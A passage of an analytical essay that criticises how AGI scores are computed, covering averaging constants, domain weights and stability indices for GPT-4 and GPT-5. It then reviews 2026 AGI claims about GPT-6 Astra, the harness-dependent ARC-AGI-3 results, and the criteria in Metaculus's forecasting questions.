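One zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are, and a harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with 0.000001, which he says can be seen as the smallest competence a test could detect. This constant works as a threshold because it sets how much a complete failure lowers the average. The next table changes only the constant and uses the current profiles, in which GPT-5 totals 57%.

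| Each zero becomes | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-4, area | GPT-5, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 39% | 12% | 36% |
| 0.0001% | 0.2% | 15% | 7% | 23% |

Every tenfold cut in the constant lowers GPT-5's geometric mean by about a fifth, and there is no natural place to stop. The preprint's reported mean of 16% doesn't match its own formula. The formula puts the domain scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a constant of 0.000001 would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%. Getting 16% requires a scale from 0 to 1, where the same constant stands for 0.0001%.

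No test of memory could distinguish an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%. Hendrycks and colleagues report scores in whole points, so the lowest score above zero in any domain is 10%, and a system could remember a few things and still get zero. 1% therefore seems a more sensible stand-in for zero than 0.0001%, though it is still a guess.

The area also rises sharply with the first point in a domain where a model had scored zero. If GPT-5 earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its total would rise from 57 to 58% and its area from 23 to 48%. If it earned one more point for speed instead, its total would also rise to 58%, but its area would rise by only about half a percentage point. Fourati shows a similar effect with a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. On the current profile, its total would be 60% and its area 54%. He takes such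 gains to mean that fixing the weakest ability does the most for overall coherence. This may be true, but the gain from one point of memory would be much smaller if the original zero had been counted as 1%.

A few more calculations on the current profile show how much the result depends on choices that have little to do with GPT-5:

- **The range of p.** GPT-5's curve is close to zero for nearly all negative values of p, so including them mainly dilutes the average. Its area is 45% if p runs from 0 to 1, 23% if it runs from −1 to 1, and about 16% if it runs from −2 to 1.
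- **The division into domains.** If storage and retrieval of long-term memories were a single domain, GPT-5 would have four of its 20 points, or 20%, and the zero would vanish. With nine equally weighted domains, its simple average would rise from 57 to 61%, its geometric mean from 15 to 54% and its area from 23 to 54%.
- **The comparison with an even system.** A system that scored 40% in everything would have an area of 40%. The system with nine perfect domains and no memory storage has an area of 38%, so it would rank below a system that is mediocre at everything.

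The second result is the most damaging because merging two headings doesn't change the model. A simple average also depends on how the list divides abilities, but here it changes by four percentage points, compared with 31 for the area.

The problem grows in an appendix, where Fourati takes the weighted geometric mean of the scores within each domain. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it failed the test of adaptation, which is worth one point of the whole checklist. GPT-4's general knowledge score falls from 80% to 6% because it lacked culture, although it had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history. This makes the rule a poor guide to what GPT-4's users would have found. GPT-5's area of 24% also rises to 36% if a zero counts as 1%, so Fourati's conclusion that 24% is an upper bound on its general competence doesn't follow.

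### Uneven scores without zeros

Strict averages work better when no score is zero. Fourati also applies his measure to 17 benchmarks that Google published with its model Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini had the largest area, at 67%. The scores he lists for two of its competitors show that the choice of average can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (39.7% against 42.3%). Much of the reversal comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. This weakness matters to someone who wants a system to operate a computer, but the arithmetic mean hides it.

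But a low score can also mean that a test is very hard. GPT-5.1's lowest score is 1.0% on MathArena Apex, a set of hard math contest problems. Leaving out this one result raises its harmonic mean from 10.8% to 27.8%. Most well-educated adults would presumably do badly on these problems too. A strict average measures balance fairly only if all the tests use comparable scales, such as one where 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. The 2025 definition aims for such a scale, but some of its pass marks match that level more closely than others.

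*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, uses a harmonic mean as its main score to favor models that do reasonably well on every task. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answered 34.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 23.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its harmonic mean was only 6.8%, against 9.8% for Gemini. R1 solved more than three quarters of the object-counting and date-calculation problems, but none in two other tasks.

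Some of those low scores may have nothing to do with reasoning. The creators found that when a model did worse than random guessing, it had usually run out of space or begun to produce nonsense before it gave an answer. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports a later run of the same tasks in which two openly available models, Llama 3.3 and Skywork-OR1, had plain accuracies of 20.3% and 20.2% but harmonic means of 8.7% and 5.3%. The testers could not extract an answer from about half of Skywork's responses, compared with 4.3% of Llama's. Such failures lower a harmonic mean more than plain accuracy if they are concentrated in a few tasks.

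### Does agreement with other benchmarks support the measure?

Fourati offers two comparisons as evidence that the area measures something real. GPT-5 has an area of 24% and an average of 58%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 60%, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 (High) about 10%, both much closer to the area than to the average. GPT-4 has an area of 7% and an average of 27%, and the 6% he cites for it on BIG-Bench Extra Hard is also close to its area.

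The first comparison depends on which set of puzzles one chooses. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 (High) scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 65.7% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-1 score is much closer to GPT-5's simple average than to its area. Two percentages on different scales can also match by accident, because a benchmark's designers choose its difficulty.

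Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen too fast for the match to last. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for Anthropic's model in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. If the area tracked these scores, both models would have areas above 90%. With Fourati's constant, a system that scores zero in any domain can't have an area above 38%, even if it is perfect in the other nine. So either these models have filled every gap in GPT-5's profile, including long-term memory, or they have improved at visual puzzles without matching gains in other abilities. Better scores on puzzles that a system can solve within one session are no reason to expect better memory from week to week.

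The comparison for GPT-4 is weaker still. The 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard belongs to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the profile describes the GPT-4 of 2023. The 6% is also a harmonic mean. GPT-4o answered 22.3% of the questions correctly, fairly close to GPT-4's simple average of 27%. The two sets of scores therefore give similar results when both are averaged the same way, whether with a strict average or a simple one.

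GPT-4o's harmonic mean of 6% depends on how the calculation treats zeros. GPT-4o scored zero on two of the 23 tasks, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* deals with zeros by adding one percentage point to every task score. If it added a tenth of a point instead, GPT-4o's harmonic mean would fall to 1%.

Two pairs of numbers are too few to show whether the area predicts a system's results on other tasks better than the simple average does. Testing this would require the profiles of many systems and their results on a task that the profiles don't include.

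### Weights from human test data

Instead of changing the average, one can change how much each domain counts. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, another single-author preprint, argues that equal weights treat all domains as equally important when research on human intelligence suggests otherwise. His weights combine two ingredients:

weight = λ × (loading on the general factor) + (1 − λ) × (structural importance)

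The loading comes from factor analysis and measures how strongly an ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Structural importance is a judgement about which abilities others depend on. Reynolds scales each to sum to 1 across the domains and varies λ from 0.6 to 0.9, which keeps most of the weight on the human data. He recommends publishing the equal-weight score alongside the resulting range of scores. He also gives an illustrative set of weights, which changes GPT-5's total as follows.

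| Domain | Weight | GPT-5's score | Change in GPT-5's total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14% | 70% | +2.8 |
| General knowledge | 13% | 90% | +2.7 |
| Mathematics | 13% | 100% | +3.0 |
| Reading and writing | 12% | 100% | +2.0 |
| Working memory | 12% | 40% | +0.8 |
| Visual processing | 8% | 40% | −0.8 |
| Auditory processing | 8% | 60% | −1.2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7% | 0% | 0 |
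| Long-term memory retrieval | 7% | 40% | −1.2 |
| Speed | 6% | 30% | −1.2 |

Reynolds's illustrative weights raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, and GPT-4's from 27% to about 30%. His sample line for a published report gives a range of 52 to 61% beside an equal-weight score of 58%. GPT-5's total under his illustrative weights is above that range.

A more serious problem is that his weights raise the score of the system that is perfect except for its amnesia, from 90% under equal weights to 93%. He introduces the proposal with a system that can't retain anything between sessions and says that it is "missing something constitutive" of general intelligence. Yet he gives memory storage less weight than hearing, and less than it had under equal weights.

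Factor loadings can't show that an ability is indispensable, because they reflect only differences between people, and nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories. Raising the weight of memory storage isn't a good way to make it a requirement. If it counted for 20% and the other domains shrank in proportion, GPT-5's total would fall to about 51%, but the system with amnesia would still score 80%. A floor is the natural way to require some memory, whatever else a system can do.

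Reynolds would eventually replace part of the human data behind the weights with experiments on AI systems. Researchers would weaken one ability at a time, for example by limiting how many steps a model can reason through, and measure how far the other scores fall. They could then choose the weights that best predict how well systems do in real use.

### The case for equal weights

Until someone runs such experiments, there is a reasonable case for equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally to prioritise breadth. Equal weights also suit anyone who doesn't know which abilities matter most in a machine, and GPT-5's scores support such caution. In people, good mathematics and a working long-term memory usually go together, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory, so weights based on human correlations would assume a pattern it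 lacks.

Weights from human data also favour what language models do best. General knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing count for 30% of the total under equal weights and 38% under Reynolds's. GPT-5 scored at least 90% in each of these domains, and they account for more than all of its seven-point rise, since the changes in the other domains nearly cancel out. Reynolds's choice isn't improper, because he took the weights from research on people, but a developer would find them convenient. Equal weights at least prevent anyone from adjusting ten separate numbers until a favoured system does well.

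Reynolds replies that equal weighting "isn't neutral", because it amounts to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. He is right that any total requires weights. Equal weights also depend on how the list divides up abilities, as the merger of the two memory domains showed. His suggestion to publish both scores is sensible, and readers would learn still more from a wider range of weights. If each domain can count for 5 to 15% of the total, GPT-5's score ranges from 43.5 to 70.5% and GPT-4's from 15.5 to 38.5%.

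So with weights in that range, GPT-5's total never reaches 75%, and GPT-4's highest total is below GPT-5's lowest. Such conclusions hold even if people disagree about the weights. But whether GPT-5 has passed 60% depends entirely on the weights chosen.

### Stability over time

Reynolds's second complaint is that a checklist that tests a system once can't show whether an ability lasts or disappears when the conditions change. Recalculating the scores can't fix this. The complaint applies less to memory storage than to the other nine domains, because the 2025 definition already tests memory storage after a delay and in a new session. Reynolds proposes three indices, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

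Profile stability measures whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same when test conditions change. Testers repeat all ten domains under altered conditions, such as after a week's delay, without external tools or with reworded questions, and correlate each new set of domain scores with the original set. The index is (1 + r)/2, where r is the average correlation, so it is 1 if the pattern is perfectly preserved and 0.5 if the new pattern is unrelated to the original. A system whose scores all fell by half would still get 1, because the pattern would not change, so Reynolds wants testers to report the change in the average score as well.

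Durable learning measures how much a system retains of what it learns. Testers teach it new facts and procedures, check immediately that it has learned them, and test it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. A system that scores 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20% has retained 75%, 50% and 25% of what it learned, which gives an index of 0.5.

Error decay measures whether a system improves when it tries again. The system gets several attempts, for example five, at tasks it initially gets wrong, with brief feedback after each attempt except the last. The index is the overall reduction in errors as a share of the initial errors, multiplied by one minus the share of the error rate's total movement that was upward. If the error rate goes from 80% to 60%, 70%, 40% and finally 20%, it falls by three quarters overall. It moves 80 percentage points in total, 10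 of them upward, so the index is 0.75 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.66.

Reynolds combines the three indices with a geometric mean, so the result again depends on what number replaces a zero. A system with 0.9 for profile stability, 0.9 for error decay and 0 for durable learning gets 0.009 if the zero becomes 0.000001, as he suggests, and 0.2 if it becomes 0.01. The choice matters less here than for Fourati's measure, because both results are far below the 0.75 at which Reynolds suggests closer monitoring.

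That trigger also requires a weighted score above 60%, which GPT-5 would meet with his illustrative weights but not with equal ones. For a safety review, he suggests a weighted score above 75%, a combined index above 0.85 and a durable learning index above 0.7 after three days. The last is in effect a floor for memory, which his weights do not impose. He stresses that all these marks are illustrative and that regulators should wait for data from many models before setting real ones.

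The indices could also help account for tool use, which the 2025 definition treats unclearly. Reynolds would test a system with all its tools, with impaired tools and with none. He imagines two systems that both score 80% on retrieving information with all their tools. One falls to 45% with impaired tools and 20% with none, while the other falls only to 70% and then 65%. The first system's score depended mostly on its tools, and he would judge a system by its score without them. This is a fair way to find out what a model can do alone, but it is less useful for judging a product whose tools are always available.

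He gives no results for any real system, and the published profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 contain too little to calculate the indices. But he predicts that if two systems have totals within five percentage points of each other and combined indices at least 0.2 apart, the more stable one will do better in actual use within six months, for example by completing more long tasks. If it doesn't, the index adds no useful information to the total. The same kind of test would work for Fourati's measure, since two systems with equal averages and very different areas should also differ in the work they can do.

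## Verdicts on released AI systems

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived."

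### The definitions behind the claims

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, Brockman said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks computer use could mark the start of the AGI era, because a model that can operate ordinary software can help with almost any office task. He set no pass mark for this criterion, so it is unclear whether he would consider Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, to be enough.

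OpenAI's definition of AGI requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which all test practical work on a computer. It gives no human scores for these tests, so readers can't tell whether Astra outperforms people.

Huang and Nvidia have used a definition of AGI resembling a checklist, according to Fox Business's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It requires a system to pass professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields with top-tier scores. Anyone applying it would still have to choose the fields and decide which scores are top-tier. Models have done well on some such tests for years, and Brockman recalled that GPT-4 got a 5 on the Advanced Placement biology exam.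 TechSpot points out that Huang had also made an AGI claim in March, six months before Astra came out. He also has a commercial interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

Gary Marcus, a co-author of the 2025 definition, objected that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions". He referred to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thinks Astra succeeds at one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. This is his own estimate, not a test result, but it is so far below eight that a more generous grader would probably reach the same verdict.

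It is also hard to see why AGI would have arrived with Astra in particular. In OpenAI's own results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Anyone who calls Astra the first AGI needs a criterion that Astra meets and Claude doesn't.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with many of the tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It also says that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, which is why it doesn't rely on a single one.

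The proposals include Turing's imitation game, intelligence tests, DeepMind's Levels of AGI and a test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that places a system in a series of automatically generated environments. Others require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, or a machine to do the jobs people are paid for. The next table gives examples, with the evidence on Astra from the comparison, OpenAI's announcement and Marcus.

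| Ability tested | Example | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Originality | Lovelace test, which requires a creation that the system's designers can't account for | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Learning in unfamiliar environments | ARC-AGI-3 | Direct test by ARC Prize |
| Scientific discovery | Robot Scientist | OpenAI's report that Astra improved two results about prime numbers |
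| Physical action | Coffee test, robot control, driving | None in OpenAI's announcement |
| A mixture of ten tasks | Marcus and Brundage's list | Marcus's estimate of one or two |

One of the prime number results concerns the gaps between primes. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce this to 186. That is good evidence of mathematical ability, but people worked with the model, so it doesn't show that Astra can do science on its own.

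The AGI Society doesn't credit Astra with OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Results from earlier GPT models may not hold for Astra either, because a new model may behave differently in conversation even if it is better at most other things.

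Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the AGI Society concluded the published evidence does not yet establish that Astra is AGI. The society's comparison distinguishes direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test, so a missing result doesn't count as a failure. The conclusion is fair, but it depends on how much evidence someone wants before calling a system AGI, and comparing a model with every proposed definition of AGI is bound to reveal gaps.

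### Other verdicts on the same model

By contrast, the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* classifies Astra as AGI, at the first of four stages, "competent AGI". A system at this stage works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days and identifies gaps in its knowledge, though it can't reliably fill them. Forrester's analysts acknowledge that Astra's learning lasts only for a single session and that it doesn't collaborate reliably, Diario TI reports.

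Forrester's first stage is much easier to reach than Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI level, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system that works in one domain under close supervision is not general in the usual sense. The verdict therefore shows mainly that Forrester uses a less demanding definition of AGI.

Some researchers would say that AGI existed years before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". His only criterion is breadth, which he thinks language models meet because people can ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system should learn better from much less material than the whole internet. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and does only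 things he could do himself, though it does them faster. Better test scores would not settle this disagreement, because these researchers require different things of a general system.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in its name. After OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still reported that outside researchers doubted the claim. Many of the doubts concerned one test, ARC-AGI-3.

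### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan a way to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

A model can't play these games without a harness, the software that passes it each new screen and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the older parts of a long conversation, which is called compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

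| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

By the 85% target that the ARC Prize competition used for its earlier puzzles, Astra would fail at every level of effort with the standard harness and pass at every level with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. At maximum effort, the test also cost less with the adapter, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 without it.

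In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI criticized the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, which it already used in its products, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI attributes the low score largely to the test set-up and says Astra's 99.9% shows that the model has saturated the benchmark.

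ARC Prize accepts both scores, but for different purposes. The standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra hasn't done. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

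The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because a company can't gain an advantage from its own software. Its result also reveals a weakness that doesn't show up with the adapter, since a person who had to rely on written notes could presumably learn to write better ones.

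TNW's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%, so these features alone can't explain Astra's 99.9%. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Both comparisons show a large improvement in the model, although Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from a set that is not fully public. The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, exaggerates the improvement because it mixes the two harnesses.

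Live Science describes the adapter as specialised software that rival developers can't use. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Rivals may also be able to get the same benefit from their own software. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% officially. Strands was testing its own product, so the result needs independent replication. If it holds up, a model can have a much lower official score than another and still be nearly as able to solve the games.

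### Human level on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% is the share of games that at least some people can solve, not an average score. On OpenAI's estimate, the average person would fall far short of an 85% pass mark. Astra's 62.7% would also fall short, but it would be above the human average. However, OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, and the human average may cover different games from those in Astra's test.

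The baseline for actions is stricter than a median of all players, because it leaves out people who gave up. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level of a game, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. If 40 out of 100 players complete a level, a system that matches the median of those 40 does at least as well as about 80 of the 100. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn the rules of a new game quickly.

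The result is weaker evidence under ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs inside the game, but not what the player learned beforehand, and Astra's training was the largest OpenAI had ever run. Bach's objection about learning from less material therefore still applies, however few moves Astra makes.

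### The 2025 pass marks in 2026

In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 definition of AGI still gave total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When OpenAI launched Astra, it did not publish an AGI score, and its results included none of the tests for which the definition sets a numerical mark. Developers have probably moved to harder tests because their models now get similar scores on the old ones. Readers therefore have to use results from other tests to judge whether newer models meet the definition's marks.

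**Mathematics.** GPT-5 already scored all ten points. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, so it would very likely pass the school and university problems in the definition. A grader could reasonably give it all ten points too.

**Induction and adaptation.** GPT-5 lost two points for induction and one for adaptation. Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where people averaged 60%. Those puzzles resemble Raven's matrices, the definition's test of induction, so Astra would probably beat at least half of people on the matrices. But full points require reaching the 90th percentile, which can't be determined from an average. In the adaptation test, a player sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can discover hidden rules, but not necessarily that it drops a rule that stops working.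 A grader could still accept the ARC-AGI-3 games as evidence, because reaching the card-sorting mark is sufficient for credit but not required.

**Hallucinations.** The pass mark is a hallucination rate under 5% on SimpleQA. OpenAI reports 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on an internal benchmark that appears to measure false claims a model makes about its own capabilities. A model could describe its own abilities accurately and still invent the date of a battle, so the published figure doesn't show whether Astra meets the mark.

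**Speed.** OpenAI says Astra works faster and better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task instead of about 75. Being faster than an earlier model doesn't show that Astra would match a typical well-educated adult on the definition's ten timed tasks.

**Memory across sessions** is the most important gap, because GPT-5 scored zero on it. The definition tests what a system remembers after at least 48 hours, in a new session and without external tools. OpenAI's closest results come from a test in which the model must find particular items in a very long text. Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. The model has the whole text available during the test, so the results show how well it uses a long context, not what it remembers two days later.

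In OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, Astra can now also write notes that survive when its context fills up, and it can search what it saw earlier. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores memories in a scratchpad or in the model itself, as long as the system learns and adapts. The 2025 definition leaves open whether such notes count, so testers could run the memory test once with notes and once without, as Reynolds suggests for tools in general, and publish both results. Until somebody does this, nobody will know how many of the ten points for memory storage Astra would earn. Forrester's analysts concede that Astra's learning is confined to one session, which gives some reason to expect a low score without notes.

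The results that attracted the most attention in September would add little to the total. If Astra kept all of GPT-5's points and earned the three missing ones for induction and adaptation, its AGI score would be 60%, compared with GPT-5's 57%. The other 40 points are for abilities such as memory, speed, vision and hearing, and getting better evidence on those would require running the definition's own tests.

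The final table gives the main verdicts. "Untested" means the evidence above contains no direct result, even where a good guess is possible. The 85% mark is the competition's earlier target.

| System | Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 definition, 100% | 57% | Not met |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2025 definition, 100% | Untested | Untested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2025 definition, memory after at least 48 hours | Untested | Untested |
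| GPT-6 Astra | 2025 definition, under 5% hallucinations on SimpleQA | Untested | Untested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2025 definition, 90th percentile on Raven's matrices | Untested | Untested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | Met |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% on ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | Not met |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% on ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | Met |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% on ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | Not met |
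| Claude Opus 5 | 85% on ARC-AGI-3, official score | 30.16% | Not met |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% on ARC-AGI-3, Strands Agents' harness | 99.95%, by the company's own test | Met, if confirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marcus and Brundage's list, eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate | Not met |
| GPT-6 Astra | Forrester's first stage | Analysts' judgement | Met |
| GPT-6 Astra | Huang's definition, top-tier scores on professional exams | Untested | Untested |
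| GPT-6 Astra | Imitation game | Untested; results from earlier GPT models only | Untested |

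## How the choice of criteria moves AGI forecasts

On 8 October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual State of AI Report with nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it, since Benaich doesn't define AGI. Benaich graded his ten predictions from the previous year and counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he grades it on all of them rather than the easiest, but he can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

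Forecasting websites publish resolution criteria, which state in advance what has to happen and who decides whether it has. For AGI, the criteria are often a checklist, so the pass marks affect both the forecast date and the eventual verdict.

### The tests for "weakly general AI"

The best-known AGI forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events. Its January 2020 question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defined AGI as a single software system that passes four tests. The last column gives the evidence on leading models such as GPT-6 Astra.

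| Test | Mark | Current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots | Pass reliably | The AGI Society cites only results from earlier GPT models |
| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to), such as WinoGrande | 90% | Very likely met, but OpenAI gave no score for Astra |
| Full maths section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, read from images of the pages | 75th percentile of that year's students (600 points in 2016) | Score very likely met |
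| Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, played from the screen with standard controls | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | No direct result |

A system must pass all four tests and must also be "unified", able for example to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in a game. This stops a developer from bundling four specialised programs. Metaculus describes the tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, which is doubtful for the SAT, since the pass mark is the 75th percentile and three quarters of the students who take it score lower.

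Metaculus later renamed the question, replacing "artificial general intelligence" with "weakly general AI" but keeping the same tests and pass marks, as shown in *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), Our World in Data's copy of the later text. A careful forecaster had no reason to change the date, though someone who went by the title might have moved it by years.

Metaculus's SAT criterion originally required that a model's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers now train models on a large part of the internet and rarely publish a full list of the contents, so outsiders can't check whether a model meets this condition, and most leading models probably don't. Some quotations of the criteria leave the condition out, so Metaculus may have dropped it. If it still applies, a model could answer every SAT question correctly and still not qualify.

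The Loebner contest appears to have lapsed after 2019, so no system can satisfy the Turing test criterion by winning the prize. But the criteria only require a test of that type, which anyone could organise. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted this as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because the contest's judges used to give the chatbots Winograd schemas. This part of the question can still be resolved, but the result now depends more on the administrators' judgement.

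The Montezuma's Revenge criterion may delay the verdict longest. One trader in Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet no because of this game and the "unified" condition. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but those games advance only when the player moves, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. The criterion limits hours of play, so a tester could arguably pause the game while the model thinks. But developers have little commercial reason to run the test.

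They may not have to, because a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it can meet the criteria is also enough. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Brockman's remarks about AGI in September don't qualify, since he wasn't talking about these four tests.

### The tests for the "first general AI system"

Metaculus opened a harder question in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria, which again require a single unified system to pass four tests:

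- A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine.
- Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- At least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by Hendrycks and others that covers many subjects.
- At least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with only one answer allowed per problem.

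The question-and-answer test requires both a minimum average and a minimum score in each subject, so a system that scored 70% in one subject and 98% in all the others would fail. A system that answered every question correctly would also fail if more than a quarter of the official answers in any one subject were wrong.

For this question, Metaculus says only that "at least some humans" can do each task, a much weaker claim than the one about a typical college-educated person. A developer could attempt the Turing test and the model car many times, because one success is enough for each.

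OpenAI reported no physical tests when it announced Astra, and building the model car is probably the hardest requirement for a company that mainly makes language models. Hendrycks and colleagues would not require it. However, neither Metaculus question directly tests whether a system remembers things from week to week, although a system that forgot everything between sessions might struggle to benefit from 100 hours of playing Montezuma's Revenge.

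### How the dates have moved

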